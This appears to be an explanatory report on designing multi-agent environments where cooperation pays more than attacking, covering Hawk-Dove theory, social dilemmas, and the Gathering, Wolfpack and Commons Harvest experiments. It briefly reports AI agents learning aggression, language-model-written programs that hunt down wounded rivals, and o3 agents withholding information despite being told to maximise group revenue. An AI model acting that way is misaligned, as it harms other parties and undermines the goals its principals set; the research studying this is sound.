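# Designing multi-agent environments in which cooperation pays better than destroying other agents

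## When attacking another agent pays

A multi-agent environment is a simulated world shared by several agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. The rules of the environment determine what those actions do, for instance how fast food regrows, whether one agent can strike another, and how long a victim stays out of play. Researchers build such worlds to study how competition and cooperation arise, and sometimes to train AI systems that will interact with one another. In many of these worlds, an agent can kill or disable another agent or wreck what it depends on, and whether agents come to do so depends largely on the rules. The design problem is to find rules under which agents gain more by leaving others able to act, even when they can attack.

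An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A learning agent adjusts its policy during its life by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards those that brought more. An evolved agent inherits its policy from a parent, with random mutations, and the policy spreads only if the agents carrying it survive and reproduce. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, trace the two processes to separate research traditions. One studies strategies that spread by selection or imitation, and the other studies individuals that respond to their own payoffs.

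Death ends an evolved agent's chance to reproduce, so selection strongly favours agents that avoid it, even if the rules include no penalty for dying. A learning agent usually comes back at the start of the next training episode, so it loses only the reward it would have collected in the meantime. Where the world has room for a fixed number of agents, killing a neighbour also opens a place that an evolved agent's offspring may fill, a benefit that a learning agent has no use for. This matters for evolved foragers that can kill each other for resources.

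### What an attacker gains and loses

Agents can learn to attack each other even when the environment gives no reward for attacking. Suppose two agents share a field that regrows ten apples every hundred steps, and each earns one point per apple and nothing for anything else. If they leave each other alone, they pick five apples each. Suppose also that each has a beam that takes the other out of play for a hundred steps. An agent that fires picks all ten apples, so the shot gains it five points. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows, so an agent that fires a few times by accident will learn to fire on purpose. In the Gathering game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), agents rewarded only for apples learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce.

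The payoff of an attack has four parts:

payoff = resources seized + competition removed − cost and risk of attacking − lost value of a living partner

This report uses this split to compare worlds with very different rules; it is not a result from the literature. In the apple field, the five extra apples count as competition removed, and they would disappear if the field regrew more apples than one agent could pick. Suppose aiming takes as long as picking one apple, and the attacker has a one-in-five chance of losing its own five apples to return fire, which is an average loss of one more apple. The attack still gains three apples. If the field also has a tree that only two agents together can shake, and it gives each of them four apples every hundred steps, removing the other agent leaves the attacker one apple worse off. If victims also drop what they carry, typically two apples, the attacker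 ends up one apple ahead.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists studied the same problem in animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why members of the same species seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. Because natural selection acts mostly on individuals, Maynard Smith and Price looked for a way that restraint benefits the individual, rather than accepting the usual answer that it benefits the species. They used the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a strategy that no rare mutant can outperform once most of a population follows it.

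"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Winning earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous blow had a 10% chance of causing one. Two Hawks, which always used dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 points each, while Mouse, which fled at the first dangerous blow, averaged 19.5 against a Hawk. Retaliator, which fought harmlessly but usually answered a dangerous blow in kind, was evolutionarily stable.

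Hawk, the total-war strategy, became stable when each blow had a 90% chance of causing injury, because striking first was then decisive. Hawk also did best when the penalty for retreating unhurt was as large as the penalty for injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. A loser has less reason to fight to the end if it can retreat and try again elsewhere.

The textbook two-strategy version of Hawk-Dove, including its formula, comes from *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Two equally strong contestants compete for a prize worth V. A hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. A dove displays, and retreats if the other escalates. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured. Two doves also have an even chance of the prize, but neither is injured.

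| Payoff to the contestant on the left | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. The hawk's average minus the dove's is (V − pC)/2. Hawks therefore do better when p is below V/C, doves do better when it is above, and the population settles at p = V/C. If V is larger than C, the difference is positive at every p, and hawks take over completely.

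When the contested resource is worth V = 4 and the injury cost is C = 10, hawks settle at 40% of the population and the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of doves. Doubling the injury cost to 20 cuts the hawks to 20% and raises the average to 1.6, because fights between hawks drop from 16% of meetings to 4% while each does twice the damage. If the injury cost is below 4, every agent plays hawk, and raising the cost within that range lowers the average payoff.

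| Injury cost C, with V = 4 | Share of hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |

Until C reaches V, raising the cost deters no agent from fighting and only makes the fights more harmful. A light penalty for fighting can therefore leave the agents worse off than no penalty.

Fighting can also disappear with V and C unchanged. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that if both contestants know who found the prize first, the rule "escalate if you found it, retreat if you came late" is stable whenever V is below C. Everyone then averages V/2 and nobody gets hurt. The opposite rule, under which the finder retreats, is equally stable, so the model doesn't predict which convention a population will adopt.

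The Hawk-Dove game counts only the resources seized (V) and the cost and risk of attacking (C). Its contestants are strangers who meet at random and then part, so beating one neither frees food for later nor destroys a useful partner. Maynard Smith (1982) admitted in *The basic model* that he had been unaware of many of the theory's assumptions when he first wrote about it with Price.

### Greed and fear

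Agents that go on sharing a world may have something to lose when relations break down. A social dilemma is a situation in which temptation or fear pushes each agent into acts that leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. In the simplest form two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe the game. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In a world with weapons, defecting usually means attacking. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if the payoffs satisfy these inequalities:

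- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last line gives the reasons to defect. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a partner that cooperates, which researchers call greed. If P > S, a player that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too, which they call fear. Both terms refer to payoffs, not emotions. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the combinations with three standard games. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

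| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, so a player does better by defecting whatever its partner does. Chicken has only greed. A player gains by exploiting a cooperator, but two defectors do worst of all. The Stag Hunt, named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together, has only fear. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperating partner, but a player that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too.

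The remedy depends on the motive for attacking. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the example of nations that would prefer peace but drift into arms races and pre-emptive wars because they worry about a neighbour's threat. Better defences would help them, but making conquest less profitable does little.

Hawk-Dove fits the same scheme, with R = V/2, T = V, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma when C is below V and as in Chicken when C exceeds V. (Strictly, the game fails the third inequality, because 2R and T + S both equal V.) Raising the cost of fighting above the value of the prize therefore removes fear but not greed, so some hawks always remain.

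Leibo and colleagues apply the word "cooperate" to whole policies, because no single action amounts to cooperation in a world that runs for a thousand steps. They train some agents under conditions that produce peaceful behaviour and others under conditions that produce aggression, pair them in every combination, and calculate R, P, S and T from the average total rewards.

### Why learners miss a cooperative outcome

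A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The Stag Hunt has two that involve no randomising: both cooperate and earn 4 each, or both defect and earn 1 each. Learners often end up in the poorer one. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explain this with a threshold. Let q be a player's estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P. Cooperating is the better choice only if q exceeds

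q* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

For the Stag Hunt above, q* is 1/2. If both players' estimates start above q*, both cooperate, each sees the other cooperate, and the estimates rise. If both start below it, both defect and the estimates fall. If S, the payoff to a lone cooperator, drops from 0 to −4, the cooperative equilibrium still gives each player 4, but q* rises to 5/6 and far fewer starting estimates lead to cooperation. The payoff to a lone cooperator therefore affects which equilibrium the players reach, even though neither equilibrium includes a lone cooperator.

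Peysakhovich and Lerer confirmed in simulated pairs that the lone hunter's payoff affects which equilibrium selfish learners reach. They also tried changing the agents instead of the game. When one agent in a pair valued its partner's reward as much as its own, the pair reached the good equilibrium more often than a selfish pair did, and almost as often as when both agents valued each other's rewards this way.

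Learning adds a further difficulty. Under independent learning, the standard method, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, which change as the others learn. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated Stag Hunt in which both players learn. Learners have to try actions at random now and then, and they can't tell a partner's random defection from a hostile one. Close to the threshold, a few random defections can push a learner below it. Every update then favours defection, and in the model cooperation never recovers.

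Ganguly and colleagues also found that making agents more cautious about uncertain rewards raises the threshold, because cooperating is the riskier action. Agents that valued their partners' rewards also stopped cooperating when the partner was noisy enough, which limits Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy. Shrinking an agent's learning steps while its partner was unpredictable worked better, but that too failed under extreme instability. These results come from a two-action game with no map or weapons.

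A single Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium. Repetition creates one, because a player can answer defection with defection. Tit-for-tat, the best-known way to do this, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that independent learners in the repeated game learned to defect with high probability. Such a learner improves its own policy as if the partner's policy were fixed, so it doesn't account for how defecting now teaches the partner to defect later. Foerster and colleagues instead had each agent improve its reward against the policy its partner would have after the partner's next learning step. Two such agents learned tit-for-tat.

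Wolfe and Plotkin worked out how much reciprocity cooperation needs. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Let r be the partner's reciprocity, or how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. One more act of cooperation loses the agent c and gains it br on average, so it raises the agent's payoff only if r exceeds c/b. If c is half of b, the partner must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

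Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 learners with random starting strategies, all playing one another. The population ended in unconditional defection when every agent learned at the same rate, but when learning rates varied, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, with payoffs close to the best possible. Both populations first stopped forgiving defections. When this happened in the mixed population, the slow learners still reciprocated enough to give the others higher payoffs for cooperating. Each agent's strategy was just two numbers, and the agent could calculate exactly which change would raise its payoff fastest. Agents in more complex environments cannot do this.

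Independent learners do not always fail to cooperate, even with simple algorithms. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies pairs of Q-learners that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. These players have three possible equilibria. In the first, both always defect. In the second, a player cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated. In the third, a player cooperates if both made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

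The learners never stop trying random actions, so they keep moving between strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer found that for some payoffs the learners cooperated most of the time. Learners stay in an equilibrium longer when the gap between their estimates for the best and second-best actions is wide, because random events then seldom reverse the order. A rule based on this gap predicted which payoffs would favour cooperation, with accuracy scores between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1. The gap depends on the payoffs T, R, P and S as well as on the learning settings, so a designer can lengthen periods of cooperation by changing the payoffs alone.

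## Gathering and Wolfpack, where scarcity and shared prizes change what agents learn

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has two actions and only has to learn when to use each. In a world with a map, it also has to learn how to find food, aim a weapon or keep up with a partner, and some of these skills are harder to learn than others. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built two such worlds in 2017, and researchers still use them. In Gathering, two agents compete for apples and can knock each other out of play. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt the same prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it.

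### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth one point. A picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, N_apple. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is removed from the game for N_tagged steps, but its rival earns no points directly for removing it.

Each agent sees a window of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. It has eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing and standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent learns independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and trains on stored moments from its past. It acts entirely at random at first, and by the end of training it acts at random on one step in ten.

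Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Without that division, long removals would make fighting look rarer than it was, because an agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is away.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps at many combinations of apple regrowth time (N_apple) and removal time (N_tagged). Agents fired their beams often where apples regrew slowly or removals lasted long, and less where apples were plentiful and removals short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose. The results were published as plots without a table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

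"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" calls the removal time "conflict-cost", which is misleading for a designer. In Hawk-Dove, the injury cost C falls on agents that choose to fight, so raising it far enough reduces fighting. In Gathering, the victim is removed, and each step of its absence gives the attacker another step to pick apples undisturbed. A longer removal makes being hit worse, but holding fire doesn't protect an agent from being hit. Lengthening removals to discourage shooting would therefore encourage it.

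### When a tag repays the time spent aiming

An illustration with invented numbers shows how regrowth and removal time interact. Suppose the field has ten apple spots and an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps. Finding the rival and hitting it twice takes ten steps, during which the attacker picks nothing. If apples regrow after 40 steps, the field yields 25 apples every hundred steps. Two agents that share it get 12.5 each, and an agent on its own gets all 25. Aiming then costs the attacker 1.25 apples, and each step of the rival's absence gains it 0.125. The tag pays if the removal lasts more than ten steps. In general, it pays when

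N_tagged × (apples per step alone − apples per step shared) > steps spent aiming × apples per step shared.

| Steps for an apple to regrow | Apples per 100 steps, sharing | Apples per 100 steps, alone | A tag pays if removal lasts more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.5 | 25 | 10 steps |
| 16 | 31.3 | 50 | 17 steps |
| 12 | 41.7 | 50 | 50 steps |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | no removal is long enough |

Abundance removes the motive to tag a rival only when two agents picking at full speed can't exhaust the field. Below that level, more apples lengthen the removal needed to make a tag worthwhile. Once apples are so scarce that one agent could pick them all, further scarcity doesn't change the required removal time, because the apples lost while aiming and the apples gained from the rival's absence shrink in proportion. In this example, a removal shorter than the aiming time is never worthwhile, however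 scarce the apples are. The example leaves out return fire, which would make attacking less worthwhile.

A designer could also remove the beam, but where agents can overuse a resource, this can make the overuse worse. The agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) harvested less sustainably without a beam than with one.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, it earns r_lone if the other wolf is outside a set distance called the capture radius. If both are within the radius, each earns r_team, which is larger. Leibo and colleagues justify the larger reward on the grounds that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

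When wolves trained with a larger bonus or a wider radius, more of them were present at each capture. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner came.

The bonus has to make up for that waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wolf needs 40 steps to catch the prey alone and 60 if it waits for its partner. Hunting together then earns more per step only if r_team is more than 1.5 times r_lone. A wider radius shortens the wait and so lowers the bonus needed.

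However, part of the radius's effect doesn't depend on learning. With a wider radius, two wolves that ignore each other will more often both be in range by chance, and those captures count as cooperative. The bonus doesn't change what counts as a joint capture, so the bonus's effect is better evidence that the wolves behaved differently.

Wolfpack, unlike Gathering, gives each agent a reason to want the other around. But the uncooperative choice in Wolfpack is to hunt alone rather than to attack the other agent, so the results don't show that a shared prize would stop agents from attacking a partner they also compete with. Testing that would take an environment with both a useful weapon and a prize that takes two agents to win.

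Sharing the prize also matters less when one hunter can catch the prey alone. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one, two or three predators to chase one prey in an open area, with each agent learning independently. They varied the predators' acceleration relative to the prey's, and whether a catch rewarded every predator or only the one that made it. Predators that accelerated at least as well as the prey caught it in nearly every episode even when alone, so partners added little. At 80% of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator seldom succeeded, and each extra predator raised the success rate.

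In that harder setting, two predators that earned separate rewards both chased the prey. When they shared the reward, one chased while the other took a different route to block the escape. Tsutsui and colleagues confirmed this split by correlating where each predator spent its time with where the prey did. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.78 with separate rewards, and 0.65 and 0.01 with shared ones. Teamwork didn't require sharing, because three predators with separate rewards also did much better than three independent hunters would have. These results come from ten training runs per condition. The predators also caught prey that people steered with a joystick, and again did so more often in larger groups.

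### Sequential social dilemmas

Because cooperation in these games is a property of whole policies, Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as an environment together with two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, that have no policy in common. An agent's payoff is its expected total reward

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R, S, T and P are the values of V when the two kinds of policy meet. The environment is a sequential social dilemma if they satisfy the social dilemma inequalities from at least one starting state.

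Aggressiveness comes in degrees, so the definition uses two thresholds. A policy with a beam-use rate below the lower threshold counts as cooperative, and one above the upper threshold counts as defecting. Policies in between count as neither.

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues used agents from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents from worlds with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They estimated the four payoffs separately for each combination of regrowth and removal time.

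Most of the combinations that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some by taking turns knocking each other out. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with Chicken and Stag Hunt at other settings.

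The estimated payoff matrix depends on which trained policies represent each side, and other policies could yield a different game. For example, a peaceful agent trained where apples are plentiful has had little practice at dodging, so it may score lower against an attacker than a peaceful agent that has been attacked more often.

*SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for multi-agent learning, extends the definition to games with any number of players, including ones in which agents maintain a public good or draw on a common resource.

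### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learners while keeping the worlds fixed. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging another agent takes time now and brings apples later. An apple 25 steps away counts for 0.78 of an apple now at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.07 at 0.9. Even patient agents didn't learn to attack where apples were very abundant, as they had nothing to gain.

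In many repeated games, patience instead promotes cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), agents on a lattice play a social dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation became negligible when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower, however many neighbours each agent had. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where agents also have reputations, raising the discount factor markedly increased cooperation. The difference from Gathering is probably timing. In a repeated matrix game, defectors gain immediately and face retaliation later, which patient agents take into account. In Gathering, the attacker's loss comes first. A designer who wants patient agents to cooperate should therefore make an attack's losses arrive after its gains, for example by giving agents partners that remember attacks.

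In both of Leibo and colleagues' games, agents that learned from a million stored steps of past experience defected less than agents that learned from 100,000, whereas more patient agents defected more. In Gathering, more experience of the rival improves an agent's ability to avoid being hit more than it improves its aim. In Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

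Network size was the only change that had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games. Larger networks made agents attack more in Gathering and hunt alone less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but an attacker has to line up shots on a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires tracking a partner. In both games, agents with larger networks did more of the behavior that was harder to learn. Both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a designer who looked only at the payoff matrix would expect network size to affect them in the same way.

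### What to expect from more capable agents

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, reports that larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity. Agents can therefore seem peaceful because they lack the skill to fight, and fighting may begin when a designer brings in better learners. A designer can test for this by making the weapon easier to use, for example by having it aim itself. If agents with small networks then start shooting, the rules already reward attacking. A more robust design makes extra skill more useful for cooperating than for attacking, as in Wolfpack.

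This evidence comes from two games and two network sizes, and the default networks had only two layers of 32 units. Later work uses far more capable systems. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two large language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the policy for Gathering as a computer program and revise it over three rounds. Ten agents shared a map with about 120 apple spots. Apples took 25 steps to regrow, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps.

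When the models saw only the average reward after each round, they wrote programs that divided the map into strips but also chased wounded rivals to finish them off. When they also saw scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote a program that gave each agent the area it could reach first and never fired. Gemini's programs collected almost the same number of apples under the two conditions, 4.58 and 4.59 per step. The field can grow at most about 4.8.

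Agents in Gallego's version of Gathering have much less reason to fight than in the original. All ten agents ran the same program, and the models that wrote it were asked to raise the average reward, so no agent could gain at the expense of the rest. The results show that capable models can find a peaceful way to divide the field, and that they may add fighting routines even when fighting gains the group nothing. They don't show what such models would write for an agent that competes with others for its own reward.

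Studies of language models in simpler games without weapons have not found a consistent relationship between capability and cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's larger models had cooperation rates of 69–72%, compared with 39–40% for its small ones. Across successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models.

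Reasoning ability doesn't determine whether agents cooperate either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that reason at length before answering often failed to sustain cooperation in a game where players contribute to a common fund, while conventional models cooperated about as well as people do. But in *CoopEval* (2026), newer models mostly defected in four social dilemmas without any mechanism to support cooperation, whether or not they were built for reasoning.

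Agents may also fail to cooperate because they lack skill, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this separately from unwillingness to share. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed, and they lost nothing by sharing it. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered every request automatically, groups of o3 agents reached 95%. When software made all the requests and the agents decided only whether to answer them, they reached 15%, so they were able to do the task but didn't share. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with group performance, though with only eight models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. A small payment for each truthful answer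 helped the models that had been withholding information.

The effect of capability may also depend on how scarce resources are. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents, most of them running different small language models, repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. Populations with varied models and individual learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, but almost never when it had room for more than half. However, the simplest agents chose at random, with a probability of trying equal to the share of agents the resource could hold, so they started with information the others lacked. Agents could crowd each other out but couldn't attack.

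### Oases of cooperation

Results like these can also depend on settings of the learning algorithm that are separate from the world's rules. *Oases of Cooperation* (Barnett and Burden, 2022) tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no map. The study used two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For each, it varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the network.

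Pairs of agents that saw the full history of a 100-round game mostly learned to defect. Q-network agents did so at almost every setting. Theory predicts this when agents know which round is last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Ending the game at a random round makes lasting cooperation possible in theory, but the agents still didn't learn it.

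Giving the agents less memory produced cooperation at a few isolated settings, the "oases" of the title. PPO agents that saw only the previous round cooperated at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9. When the learning rate was ten times higher, one agent learned tit-for-tat while the other learned to defect, and the pair mostly defected. Q-network agents that saw the last five rounds cooperated moderately at a learning rate of around 0.00005 and a discount factor of around 0.8.

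Barnett and Burden also trained agents against a fixed opponent before pairing them with each other. Q-network agents that had learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player switched to constant defection almost as soon as they met another learner. A harsher opponent, which played tit-for-tat until a random moment and then defected forever, taught agents to retaliate. PPO agents trained this way later cooperated with each other in about 90% of sampled situations, but they lost most of their tendency to retaliate, so a defector could have exploited them.

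A single cooperative setting in a wide search may be a lucky run, so these isolated settings are better evidence that cooperation is fragile than of which values to use. If a designer compares two sets of rules at only one learning rate, the result may reflect the learning rate more than the rules. The Gathering results are somewhat reassuring, because scarcity raised aggression in agents with small and large networks alike.

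In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a lattice, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. One Q-network made all the agents' decisions, and each setting was run 30 times. Cooperation fell as the agents explored more during training, and it fell further when the payoffs favoured defecting more strongly. The decline was smooth, unlike the sudden jumps in Barnett and Burden's results.

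More exploration also shrank the gap between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting almost to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer used a similar gap to predict how long simpler learners would keep cooperating. Weng and Lee found two changes that made cooperation less sensitive to exploration. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, had this effect but greatly reduced cooperation overall. Giving the network information about how far training had progressed and how much the agents were exploring worked better, and cooperation then held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased.

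## Commons Harvest, where the weapon also protects the resource

In Gathering, a picked apple returns after a fixed delay, so agents can fight over the field but can't ruin it. In Commons Harvest, an apple returns sooner when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can therefore destroy each other's food supply by overharvesting, even without a weapon. In the best-known experiment on this game, removing the weapon made this destruction worse.

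Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind ran that experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or groundwater, is hard to fence off, and each user leaves less for the others. In the game, each apple is worth one point, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and agents learn independently with small Q-networks like those in Gathering. As in Gathering, each agent has a beam and earns no points for a hit, but here a single hit removes the target from play for a fixed 25 steps.

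### How a patch dies

At every step, each empty apple spot has a chance of regrowing that depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

In a hypothetical patch far from other apples, five spots form a cross, and each spot is within two squares of the other four. The patch's average growth is the number of empty spots times each spot's chance of regrowth.

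| Apples left standing | Empty spots | Apples regrown per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that always leaves three apples standing collects about 100 over an episode. An agent that strips the patch collects five.

An agent alone on a patch benefits from holding back, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent on a small map learned a nearly optimal, sustainable policy. Sharing the patch weakens that incentive. Suppose an agent picks one of the last three apples. It gains a point, but the patch now needs about 33 steps to replace that apple, and the group would have collected 3.3 apples in that time. A lone agent bears the whole loss. If four agents share the patch equally, each loses only 0.8 of an apple, so the agent gains from the extra pick even when the other three hold back. When the others don't hold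 back, restraint is worth even less, because they take whatever a careful agent leaves. Economists call the result the tragedy of the commons.

### Four measures of a group

An agent's own reward is a poor measure of how the group is doing, because agents can get better at picking apples while everyone's harvest shrinks. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures, which recent work such as *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still uses. Suppose N agents play for T steps. Let Rᵢ be agent i's total reward, tᵢ the average step at which it collects a reward, and Oᵢ the number of steps it spends out of play. Each measure is an average over episodes.

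- Efficiency, U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T, is the group's reward per step.
- Equality, E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), compares every pair of agents. It is 1 when all earn the same and 1/N when one agent takes everything.
- Sustainability, S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, is high when agents are still finding apples late in the episode.
- Peace, P = (NT − (O₁ + … + O_N)) / T, is the average number of agents in play.

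If two agents earn 30 and 10 points, equality is 0.75. Sustainability is about 500 for agents that pick steadily for 1,000 steps, and about 100 for agents that strip the map evenly over the first 200 steps and then find nothing. If twelve agents are hit 120 times in an episode, they lose 3,000 steps in total, and peace falls from 12 to 9.

The peace metric measures only time lost to the beam. Twelve agents that never fire but leave the map bare by step 200 still get a perfect score of 12, so a designer who tracked peace alone would miss the resource's collapse.

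### Tragedy, then recovery through fighting

Perolat and colleagues found that training went through three phases on a large open map. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents moved roughly at random and picked whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. Firing the beam brought no benefit, so the agents soon stopped using it and peace rose.

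The agents then became good at finding apples. They picked faster than the patches could regrow, and about halfway through each episode no apples were left. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. Agents first learned to hit rivals when apples were very scarce, and later did so when apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their starting levels. Each hit removed a harvester for 25 steps, which gave the patches time to regrow.

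Agents trained on the same map with the beam disabled ended with considerably lower sustainability and often used up the apples before the episode was over. This comparison is the main evidence against simply deleting the attack. It comes from one map and appears only as plotted curves, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The beam helped by reducing the number of agents picking apples at any moment, not by teaching them to leave apples unpicked. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses the same game to study reputation, also attributes the recovery in the earlier results to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. If that is right, a designer might get a similar effect by putting fewer agents on the map.

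The fighting did not lead to the best outcome for the group either. Perolat and colleagues mixed policies that use the beam with policies that don't, in different proportions, and plotted the average reward of each kind. Late in training, an agent earned more with a policy that fired, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium had every agent firing. The group earned most when seven agents did not fire. Some firing protected the apples, but because each agent earned more by firing, the group fired more than was useful.

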